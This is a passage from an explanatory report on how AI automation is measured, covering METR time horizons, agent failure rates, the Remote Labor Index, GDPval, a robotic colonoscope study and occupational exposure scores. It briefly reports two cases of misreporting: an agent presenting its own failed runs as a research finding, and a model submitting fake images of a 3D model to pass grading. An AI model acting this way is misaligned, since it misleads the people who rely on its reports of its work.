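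According to METR, even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job, partly because of these limits and partly because most jobs involve other people and results that a program can't score. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that a program can't score, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

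OpenAI's internal figures suggest how much the kind of task matters. Udinmwen reports, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), that the company's agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. If longer tasks are harder, the agents' 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work is at most a few hours, compared with roughly 40 hours on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap at 80% success, where horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's. Those ratios are less reliable because the projected horizons are extrapolated from an index of many benchmarks, not measured by METR, and because a high threshold like 80% is sensitive to impossible tasks. If a tenth of a company's requests were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 89% of the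 others to reach 80% overall. The roughly tenfold gap at 50% is a better guide, and it is large enough to matter for anyone planning around a "one-week" agent.

### Do agents fail at a steady rate?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses a version of the compounding formula to explain why an agent that can do a day's work may fail at two days' work. He assumes that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If its chance of getting through Monday's work is 50%, its chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's is 25%. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so the time horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance.

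This simple model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. It also predicts that the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes. Human success fell more slowly than a steady failure rate would predict. People completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, which implies about 6% of 12-hour ones, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better than AI agents at fixing their earlier mistakes, though a mixture of stronger and weaker people could produce the same pattern.

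Ord has since changed position and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao argues that METR's curve can't establish this. If agents had a 10% chance of failing each hour on half of the tasks and a 50% chance on the other half, they would fail 30% of all tasks in the first hour. In the second hour they would fail only 24% of the remaining tasks, because they would already have failed many of the hard ones. The failure rate would seem to drop, although it stayed constant for every task.

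If an agent failed at a constant rate throughout each task, requiring it to succeed four times in a row instead of once would divide its horizon by four, however much the tasks differed in difficulty. In another analysis that Zhao cites, the horizon was divided by only about 2.3 to 2.4. Taken at face value, this means agents become *more* likely to fail as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's later view. But that holds only if the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that lasts one hour in total.

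Zhao tested whether steps get harder inside a longer task, in four experiments on two openly available models. A program could check each step of the task separately. In all four experiments, when Zhao asked for twice as many steps, the models made more mistakes on the early steps that both versions shared. The largest cause was the longer lists of material in the longer version. A developer who tests steps separately and multiplies the results can therefore overestimate how well a model will do the whole task, because the same steps may be harder inside a long task.

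Other measurements also show reliability falling with length, although the details differ. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found that agents' success followed the formula pⁿ, where p is the chance of success at each step and n is the number of steps. Larger models did better at each step but levelled off short of perfection. Mittal projected 42% success at the lengths typical of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 24% over 100 steps, which is equivalent to about 98.6% per step. Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps and not to the amount of text, because limiting how much text an agent could keep in view made the decline steeper. Zhao's lists did seem to matter, but the two results may be compatible, since an agent can do worse both when it has too much material and when it can't see what it did earlier.

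*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs of 10 open models on 396 tasks, grouped into four bands by length. GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on the short tasks but fourth on the longest, while Llama 3.3 70B rose from fifth to third or fourth. Adding a simple memory of earlier events did not help, and a plain loop of reasoning and acting did better on long tasks. The models are now old, so their rankings matter little, but a company that chose its agent by results on short tasks could have picked the wrong one for long work.

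### Automating most of the hours

Even if an agent finishes its share of the work, the remaining work limits how much time it can save. If AI instantly does the part that took 90% of the working hours, the other 10% still takes as long as before, so the whole job gets done at most ten times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If people also spend a fifth of the time saved on checking the results, the checking takes 18% of the original hours. Together with the 10% that AI didn't take over, that leaves 28% of the hours, so the job gets done only about 3.6 times faster.

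Faster checking can then help more than further automation. If AI takes over 95% of the hours instead of 90%, and checking still uses a fifth of the time saved, the speed-up rises to about 4.2. If AI stays at 90% but checking takes half as long, the speed-up is about 5.3. Running many agents at once does not remove the limit, because a person still has to do the remaining work and check the results for each project.

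For this reason METR warns against converting a time horizon directly into a speed-up. The conversion requires knowing how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking output and doing parts by hand. Doubling the horizon also may not double the amount of automation. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure could take longer to fix.

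OpenAI's agents still often needed human help in 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI counted these tasks as successes even though the agents had not finished them alone. Its researchers ran more experiments each in August than ever before, and the increase went along with heavier use of agents. OpenAI also had much more computing power by then, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

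## How can an evaluation measure the whole job?

OpenAI counted rescued tasks as successes, which is reasonable for tracking research but can't measure how much of a researcher's job the agents could take over. No test yet covers a whole job, including the clients, the colleagues and the responsibility for mistakes. Several methods come closer than scoring single steps, though each has a weakness.

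### Validity

A test is valid if it measures what people take its score to mean. A mathematics test full of long word problems may partly measure reading. Psychologists call this idea *construct validity* and developed it in the 1950s for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), a team led from the University of Oxford, applied the idea to AI in *Measuring what Matters*. They had 29 experts assess 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

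| What the experts looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Tasks invented for the test, at least in part | 40.7% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to | 53.4% |
| Comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

A complete real-world task can still be only one step in a job. Writing a correct database query from a question in plain English is one such task, but an analyst who has to find out why sales fell may write dozens of these queries.

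Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, as an example. They consider it generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but less clearly valid as a measure of general logical reasoning. They also note that exams written for students without calculators use convenient numbers, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle awkward ones.

The percentages are approximate, because two experts who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most widely quoted.

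Two kinds of validity matter most for claims about automation. *Content validity* is whether the test covers all the important parts of the work, and *predictive validity* is whether the score predicts how well the system will perform in use.

### Listing every step

To check content validity, an evaluator can list everything the work involves and mark what the test covers. Epoch AI did the first half of this for AI research, listing more than sixty tasks in six categories and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. It modeled the list on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. With such a list, a reader can see that a test of writing experiment code leaves out deciding which experiment to run.

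The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and the researchers asked readers to point out missing tasks. Epoch AI acknowledges that even with a perfect list, someone would still have to measure how well AI does each task.

A coverage percentage also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the work. SRT-H did one of the three large parts of a gallbladder removal, so its coverage is a third. But if the evaluator lists the robot's 17 actions separately and the other two parts as one entry each, coverage becomes 17 out of 19, or 89%. Weighting each entry by the time it takes a surgeon would remove most of this distortion. However, this weighting would still give little weight to decisions such as which tube to cut, which take seconds but determine everything else.

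### The same task with and without guidance

Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark that researchers at Stanford University released in 2024, tests AI agents on each task in two ways. Its 40 tasks come from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. In an unguided run, the agent gets the task and its files and has to find the flag alone. In a guided run, it answers a series of questions that lead towards the flag, such as which file holds a password, and the last answer is the flag.

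This gives three scores: the share of flags an agent finds alone, the share it finds with guidance, and the average share of questions it answers. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview answered about 47% of the questions but found only 10% of the flags. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best without guidance, at 17.5%, and solved only problems that the fastest human team had finished in 11 minutes or less. The hardest problem had taken the fastest team almost 25 hours. Current models are far stronger, but the gap between 47% and 10% illustrates why an evaluation should score whole tasks as well as steps.

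If an agent fails alone but succeeds with guidance, it probably had the skills and lacked a plan. In 2024, guidance made little difference. GPT-4o went from five flags to seven and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from seven to six, and changes that small could easily be due to chance.

Guiding an agent with questions about the intermediate steps reveals part of the answer. Nobody lists those steps in a real break-in, so a guided score overstates what the agent could do alone. The questions also follow the route that a person took, so an agent that finds the flag another way may miss several of them and get a low step score on a task it completed.

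### Work judged against a professional's

Another approach is to ignore the steps and test whether a client would accept the result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects, most collected through Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The projects include product designs, architectural drawings, animations, audio, data analysis and small games. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built the index.

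Each project consists of the client's written brief, the files needed for the work, and the product a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent receives the brief and the files. Three people then compare its product with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects where the agent's product is at least as good as the professional's.

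In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Clients had paid $1,720 for those six, 1.2% of the $143,991 they had paid for the full set, so the successes were mostly among the cheaper projects. About 18% of the agents' products had corrupted files, and one typical fault was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

The following month Mantas Mazeika, the lead researcher, told Tech Brew (2025) that agents couldn't yet automate people's jobs, but that things "could look very different in five years". The results changed a great deal within a year. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A table on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives it an automation rate of 41.3%,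 compared with 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about six points either way, so Fable 5.2's lead is too large to be chance.

Part of the July improvement came from the software around the model. A second agent played a demanding client, opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent faulty work back. The Center for AI Safety also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project and the other models up to $50. Freelancers check their drafts too, so using a second agent is legitimate, but the automation rate reflects the model, the software and the budget together.

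Mazeika and colleagues state that the index excludes projects that need conversation with the client (such as tutoring), work in teams (such as project management), physical work, and work whose results take time to appear. They also checked that every brief contained enough information to finish the project, whereas a freelancer often has to find out what a vague client wants. Freelancers also have to find clients and deal with complaints. An agent that scored 100% could therefore still be worse than people at the excluded work.

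Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading against detailed checklists but gave them up, because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Epoch AI used checklists to test models on work its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the checklist items on average. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if a staff member had submitted it.

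The missing 35% was often the important part. An average over rubric items gives partial credit for work that nobody can use yet. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that six models, including the two newest, still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

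Epoch has also removed one of these tasks, making a basic chart, from the test. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now uses AI for part of that work. Removing the task makes sense for finding out what is left to automate, but it lowers the score. If an evaluator drops every task that AI masters, the average can stay low while AI takes over most of the work.

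### GDPval and the briefing problem

OpenAI released GDPval, a test of professional work, in September 2025. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy wrote the tasks based on their own work, such as producing a legal brief, a nursing care plan or an engineering drawing. Other professionals compare the AI's product with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

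GPT-5's work was at least as good as the expert's in about 39% of GDPval tasks, but in only 1.7% of Remote Labor Index projects. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the difference to GDPval's focus on tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration. They say these tasks show how AI can help people, but not whether it can finish a project alone.

GDPval also sets out each task in advance. When the task is a care plan, someone has already decided that the client needs one, gathered the records and described the format. The agent gets one attempt and can't ask questions. On the job, a nurse may spend longer finding out what is wrong than writing the plan. But the Remote Labor Index also supplies a complete brief, so briefing can't explain why GPT-5 did so much worse on it than on GDPval. The likelier reasons are that the Index's projects are longer and that many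 require video, three-dimensional models or sound, which the agents of 2025 handled badly.

One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* reports that the AI lost to the experts mainly because it formatted results poorly or missed instructions, and much less because of factual errors. The newsletter's author expected the next generation of models to beat the experts on average, and by December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat them on 70.9% of the tasks. The author still thought AI was not ready to replace jobs, because the test measured "not jobs but tasks".

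Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) praises the care that went into GDPval, which took hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars, but considers such benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will do people's jobs. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, who sell a rival approach, argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that it is a mistake to choose a benchmark's fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few of them. Whether that objection holds depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Someone tracking the most advanced models may well prefer chip design and cybersecurity, but a test of how much of the economy's work AI can do has to include government and property.

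### Counting interventions and human minutes

None of these scores measures how much work remains for people. The simplest way to measure it is to count how many times people intervene per finished task. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls on developers of medical robots to report accuracy, how often clinicians override or change the system's proposals, and how well the system recovers from failures.

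The number of interventions depends partly on the supervisor, because a nervous one takes over earlier than a relaxed one and makes the robot look worse. A count also treats a one-second correction the same as an hour of repairs. Fewer interventions don't always mean less danger, because *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* warns that a surgeon who rarely takes over may lose skill and lose track of the operation. It recommends measuring the hand-over, including how quickly the robot detects a problem and hands over control.

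A better measure for an employer is the number of human minutes spent per finished task, including time spent writing the instructions, watching the AI, and checking and repairing its work. METR (2025) came close to measuring this. It scored an agent's work on real open-source software both with automatic tests and by manual review. None of the code that passed the tests was ready to use. METR estimated that making it ready would take a programmer 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time needed to do the whole task by hand. The agent would therefore save up to two-thirds of the programmer's time on such a task, less the time spent writing the instructions and reviewing the code.

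The Remote Labor Index can provide a rough estimate of the human time an agent saves on freelance work. Suppose a client gives an agent projects of the median length, 11.5 hours, and 41.3% of its work is acceptable. The client spends 11 minutes checking each product, the average for the index's evaluators, and hires a freelancer to redo the failures from scratch. People then spend about 416 minutes per finished project instead of 690, a saving of 40%. But the evaluators had a professional's finished version for comparison. If a client without one needs two hours for each check, the saving falls to 24%.

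That estimate assumes the agent fails as often on short projects as on long ones. The Center for AI Safety did find that the usual pattern, in which AI struggles more with tasks that take people longer, did not hold on the index.

Companies often keep the necessary data to themselves, as the driverless taxi companies did with their figures on remote help.

### Repeating the run and changing the conditions

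Repeated runs, like METR's, guard against a lucky success, but success in one setting may not carry over to another. To test this, an evaluator has to change something deliberately, for instance by rephrasing the question, moving the instruments or dropping an object the robot was holding.

A measure of one component can look almost unchanged when other comparisons show large differences in finished work. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, reviewed 220 studies and found only seven that tested the same skill both in a simulation and on a real robot. The success rate on the real robot was up to 50 percentage points lower in some comparisons and 10 points higher in one. Average position errors, where studies reported them, differed by at most 0.61 mm between the simulation and the real robot.

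Each change to the setting requires another set of runs. Testing ten settings with 60 runs each takes 600 runs, and those runs cover only the changes the evaluator thought of.

### A colonoscope in a model colon

*In vitro development of the Autonomous Colonoscope Robot System (ACRS)* (Kume, Taira and colleagues, June 2026) shows how to combine these methods. A colonoscope is a flexible tube with a camera that doctors use to look for cancer in the large intestine. In the study, a robot inserted one into a training model of the colon, steering by the camera image. An expert who had done more than 10,000 colonoscopies provided the training data by operating the same robot manually.

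The researchers ran the robot 87 times. They graded a run Level 4 if the robot reached the end of the colon with no takeover, and Level 3 if a person had to take over because the software couldn't decide what to do. They excluded 15 runs because lubricating gel had stuck to the tip of the scope and the software couldn't interpret the image. Of the other 72 runs, 62 were Level 4 and 10 were Level 3 with one takeover each. The study's Level 4 success rate was therefore 86.1%.

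| Part of the claim | What the data support |
|---|---|
| Steps covered | Inserting the scope to the far end of the colon. People worked the lens cleaning, suction and air supply with foot switches, and the robot did not withdraw the scope, look for growths or remove them |
| Operating conditions | One training model in the simplest of its six arrangements, without the loops that make real insertions hard. The training data came from the same arrangement |
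| Human intervention | No takeover in 62 runs and one in each of 10. In 15 more, the lens needed cleaning |
| Acceptance standard | The scope reached the far end. Force limits applied, but nobody could measure pain or injury |

Leaving out the 15 excluded runs is fair when measuring how well the robot steers when it can see, and gives a success rate of 86% (62 of 72). But those runs count as failures when measuring how often it can insert a colonoscope with no help, because somebody would have had to clean the lens. The success rate is then 71% (62 of 87), with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 80%. Kume and colleagues report the exclusions in the body of the paper, but their abstract counts only the other 72 runs.

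The Center for AI Safety faced a similar choice in July, when American export controls interrupted its test of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects. It reported both the model's score on the finished projects, 16.1%, and the score if the model had failed all the others, 14.6%.

The robot took 2.92 minutes on average in its Level 4 runs, compared with 1.43 minutes for the expert by hand and 2.97 for trainees. Someone had to be ready to take over from the robot, so an expert who supervised it would spend about twice as long as they would doing the insertion themselves. The robot also pushed harder than the expert, with an average force of 8.2 newtons against 5.5. This was well below its safety limit of 20 newtons but could matter in a living patient.

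The data support this sentence: "In 87 attempts to insert a colonoscope into a simplified model of the colon, a robot reached the far end 62 times without a takeover and 10 times with one, and gel on the lens spoiled the other 15." Kume and colleagues write that their results do not establish readiness for patients. But a reader who takes only the label and the percentage from the abstract could easily write that a robot does colonoscopies at Level 4 with 86% success.

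### Reporting several dimensions instead of one level

Kume and colleagues gave Level 4, normally the grade for a complete procedure, to single runs of one step, and they explain how they adapted the scale. The grade correctly reflects that nobody took over, but it doesn't indicate that the colon was a model.

*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* proposes three separate scales. It borrows the idea from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose working group rated unmanned vehicles on their independence from people, the difficulty of their surroundings and the complexity of their mission. The surgical version keeps the familiar 0 to 5 for autonomy and adds two scales from 1 to 5:

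| Scale | Lowest grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | A training device for hand-eye coordination | Living tissue that moves and changes shape |
| Task | A simple exercise, such as moving pegs | A complex surgical task, such as stopping acute bleeding |

By these definitions, the colonoscope robot would score about 2 for its surroundings. SRT-H, which worked on organs from dead pigs, would score 4, and the program that cut out the appendix in live rabbits would score 5. All three systems moved the instruments by themselves, so a single autonomy level doesn't capture most of the difference between them. Car engineers already pair an autonomy level with the conditions in which it applies.

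The two added scales don't measure how often the system succeeded or how much of the operation it did, so SRT-H would get the same grades if it had clipped one tube instead of two. Evaluators may also disagree about grades, as reviewers did when they put the da Vinci robot at Level 0 and Level 1, and with three scales they could disagree about each one. Wu and colleagues propose an assessment with more parts, covering the boundaries of the task, autonomy, safety, fit with the hospital's work and the people involved. For most readers, a few counts like those in the colonoscope table would be more useful than any set of grades.

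### What whole-task tests cost

Whole-task tests are slow and expensive. On the Remote Labor Index, three people each spend an average of 11.4 minutes on each of 240 products, or about 137 hours of grading per agent. At July's limit of $150 per project, running Fable 5 on the full set could cost up to $36,000. By contrast, a program can grade the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified without human review.

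AI graders cannot yet replace human ones. The Center for AI Safety adjusted automatic graders on older models, then tested them on new ones. The graders ranked the models roughly correctly, but they overstated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the 3D model itself. Automatic grading may therefore be good enough for comparing two agents, but people need to check a sample to support a claim about how much work an agent can do.

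Human graders have limits too. Graders for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025, when most of the agents' work was plainly bad. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the products become more complex, and hiring experienced graders and giving them more time will cost more.

A whole-task test also reveals little when every system fails. In October 2025 the best and worst agents on the index were only four projects apart. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had graders compare two agents' products and choose the one closer to completion. These comparisons showed that newer models were generally improving, even on projects that none of them could finish.

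Tests of single steps are better than tests of the whole job at locating a fault. In the colonoscope study, the software that recognises what the camera is looking at was more than 95% accurate on most kinds of image, but between 74% and 96% accurate on folds in the bowel wall. Folds overlap most in the sigmoid colon, the bend near the start, and seven of the ten takeovers happened there. The engineers would not have known where to look from the success rate alone.

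But the same study shows why scores on individual steps can't replace a test of the whole run. The software chose the same steering speed as the expert only 67% of the time. It made a new decision every 0.05 seconds, or about 3,500 in an average insertion, so the robot would never have finished if one wrong choice could spoil a run. It usually finished because most differences from the expert did no harm and because it could back up and try again, which it did nearly five times per insertion on average.

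The most serious objection is that it is unsafe to let an untested robot attempt a whole operation on a patient to find out where it fails. Kume and colleagues plan to test theirs on harder arrangements of the model, then on pig colons, then on live animals, and finally in closely supervised trials on selected low-risk patients. Before the patient trials, evaluators can let the robot fail and count every failure. In patients, a doctor has to step in early, so the data will miss some failures, as they do when a safety driver brakes in a self-driving car.

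## What happens to job forecasts when tasks are counted as jobs?

An evaluation can establish how much of a job's work a system does, but an employment forecast also has to estimate how many people employers will still want afterwards. Forecasters, and even more often the people who quote them, have skipped that estimate and treated an automatable task as a lost job. Several of the best-known forecasts include accounts clerks, whose job has had a more complicated history than most of those forecasts implied.

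### 47% or 9%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated how likely it was that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. A statistical model trained on those labels then rated all 702 using traits such as how much persuasion or finger dexterity the work needs. It rated bookkeeping and accounting clerks at 98%. The study became famous for its finding that occupations rated above 70% accounted for roughly 47% of American jobs (Broady, Dunson and Barr, *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, 2026).

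The 47% includes everyone who holds certain job titles. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear, but many people who repeated the figure left that out.

In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different work. They related Frey and Osborne's ratings to the tasks that individual workers reported doing in an international survey. Only 24% of American bookkeeping and accounting clerks, for example, did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. By this method, about 9% of jobs were above the 70% line, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries.

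The fall from 47% to 9% depends partly on the cut-off. Suppose an occupation with 100 workers has a rating of 72%, so all 100 count as high-risk. A survey then shows that half of them deal with customers for much of the day. If those 50 get 62% and the other 50 get 82%, the average is still 72%, but only 50 jobs count as high-risk. The 9% is the better count of jobs that a machine could take over almost completely. A clerk rated at 62% could still lose a large part of the work, so the other 91% of jobs aren't necessarily safe.

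Broady and colleagues checked what happened to 70 of the occupations between 2019 and 2024:

| Frey and Osborne's rating | Occupations | Occupations that shrank | Average change in employment | Average change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (70% or more) | 36 | 21 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate (30% to 70%) | 18 | 11 | −6% | +21% |
| Low (under 30%) | 16 | 8 | +8% | +22% |

The ratings did contain some information. Employment of telemarketers, rated 99%, fell by 51%, and the low-risk group was the only one that grew on average. But employment of fashion and other models, rated 98%, rose by 131%. The averages give every occupation the same weight whatever its size, and without the models the high-risk average would be a fall of about 6%, the same as for the moderate group. The 70 occupations are not a representative sample, because they come from a Microsoft study that listed the occupations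 most and least suited to its Copilot assistant. The period also includes the pandemic.

The 2013 ratings were too low for some kinds of work. Frey and Osborne gave writers a 3.8% probability of automation and mathematicians 4.7%, because they considered creative work hard to automate. Microsoft now lists both among the occupations most suited to Copilot. Even so, employment in the most suited occupations rose by about 4% from 2019 to 2024, while employment in the least suited fell by about 1%. Those figures end before coding and other AI agents came into wide use, so they are evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024.

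### What an exposure score measures

Since 2023 most forecasts have used *exposure*, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. The most influential scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), an OpenAI-led paper by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues. People and GPT-4 each rated the tasks in the O*NET database on whether a large language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering the quality.

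In the version that most later studies use, a task scores 1 if a language model alone is enough, 0.5 if it also needs extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main result as 80% of American workers having at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% having at least half.

Suppose an accounts clerk has ten tasks that take equal time. A language model alone could speed up three, four more would need extra software, and three would stay as they are. With full credit for the first three and half credit for the next four, the score is (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 10, so the job is "50% exposed". But if each sped-up task were done exactly twice as fast, the minimum that counts, the clerk would save 15% of the working week with the language model alone and 35% with the extra software as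 well. The half credit is one of several choices that *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) tests. The same clerk is 30% exposed if tasks that need extra software get no credit, and 70% if they get full credit.

Readers have often taken exposure scores for forecasts of job loss. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas describes a recent case. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spent a weekend making a dashboard that ranked occupations by exposure to AI, and it spread widely on social media as a guide to which jobs would disappear. Karpathy then explained that a language model had produced the scores as a quick measure of how digital each job is. The project's website had carried that caveat from the beginning.

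Eloundou and colleagues warned that their analysis would be largely invalid if lists of tasks don't capture how people really do their work. Lund and colleagues add that such lists leave out knowledge that workers can't easily put into words, relationships with clients and colleagues, and the way one task leads into another. The scores also reflect early-2023 technology, so they can understate what AI does now. The raters did not have in mind agents that complete whole freelance projects, as in the Remote Labor Index.

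Exposure scores also ignore who is liable for a mistake. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) tries to correct this by adding a second score for the harm an AI failure could cause. It gives an automation score of zero to any activity in which a failure could injure or kill someone. That rule is too strict, because it would have ruled out Waymo's driverless taxis. Liability makes companies automate more slowly and carefully, and how much more slowly depends on the safety record they can show.

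### The same job, rated by different models

Because rating thousands of tasks by hand is slow, researchers increasingly ask a language model to do it. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three newer models the same instructions and the same tasks, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between them. Yin reports in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026) that, when the original GPT-4 is included, the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranges from 14% to 51%. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower, according to Northwestern's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*

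The choice of language model used to rate jobs' exposure to AI can change a finding about employment. When Yin and colleagues compared American counties, they found that exposure was linked to a significant fall in employment using one model's scores, and to a rise too small to distinguish from zero using another's. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work, which a list of tasks describes least well. Some of the disagreement may arise because the models are asked what "a language model" can do, and a model trained in 2025 may base its scores on more capable systems than GPT-4 did.

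The scores may also measure something other than AI. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, finds that two of the most cited sets, including the GPT-4 ratings, largely measure how much mental work an occupation involves. Anything that mainly hurts office workers, such as a slump in technology hiring, would then look like an effect of AI. The main finding of a 2026 paper that uses the Eloundou scores is also its title, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*.

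### What people use AI for

Another approach looks at which tasks people give to AI. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined the Eloundou scores with records of how people use Claude. They counted a task as covered only if AI could theoretically do it and people used Claude for it often enough at work. Tasks that Claude did by itself got full weight, and tasks where it assisted a person got half. They also weighted each task by the time it takes.

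In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical score was 94% and observed coverage was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%, and data entry keyers had 67%. About 30% of workers had no observed coverage, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders. Authorising a prescription refill and passing it to the pharmacy illustrates the gap between theoretical and observed scores. Eloundou and colleagues rated this task as fully exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a language model could speed it up but never saw Claude do it. Laws, missing software and the need for a person to check the result can limit the use of language models for a task.

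Claude's records miss work that people do with other assistants, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, so 33% is probably too low as a measure of all AI use. Observed coverage is still slightly related to independent job forecasts, while the theoretical scores alone are not. For every 10 additional points of observed coverage, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less employment growth in an occupation between 2024 and 2034.

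### From hours saved to people employed

Even a perfect measure of the work AI does would not be enough to forecast the number of jobs, which also depends on output. If AI takes over 90% of the work in making a product, each unit needs a tenth of the human hours it did before. A company that needed 100 people then needs 10 if its output stays the same, 50 if output grows fivefold, and 100 if output grows tenfold. In general, the new headcount is the old one multiplied by the share of work left to people and by the ratio of new output to old.

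Dario Amodei described the most favourable of these cases at an Anthropic event in May 2026. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, takes Amodei to mean that the remaining work would expand to fill the day. Gans points out that lawyers at a firm that automated this much of their work might also end up with less work and fewer colleagues.

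Whether output grows enough depends on how customers respond to a lower price, which economists call the *elasticity* of demand. An elasticity of 1 means that a price cut raises sales just enough to keep total spending the same. If wages were the only cost and the whole saving went to customers, automating 90% of the work would cut the price to a tenth, with these results:

| Elasticity of demand | Growth in output | People employed, from 100 |
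|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10 |
| 0.3 | Twofold | 20 |
| 0.7 | Fivefold | 50 |
| 1 | Tenfold | 100 |
| 1.3 | Twentyfold | 200 |

Wages are seldom the only cost. If they make up half of the total, the same automation cuts the price by only 45%, and demand would need an elasticity of nearly 4 to keep all 100 people employed. Tenfold growth in demand is therefore hard to achieve for most products. It is especially unlikely for an accounts department, since a company doesn't receive more invoices just because it can process them cheaply. Demand for software could grow much faster, because people might find many new uses for it if it were cheap.

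### When the remaining task becomes more valuable

People have more time for the remaining 10%, but the table assumes they do it exactly as before. The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb built a model that accounts for this extra time. It extends Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In that theory, a product's value comes from multiplying together the quality of every task in it, so one bad task can ruin the whole product.

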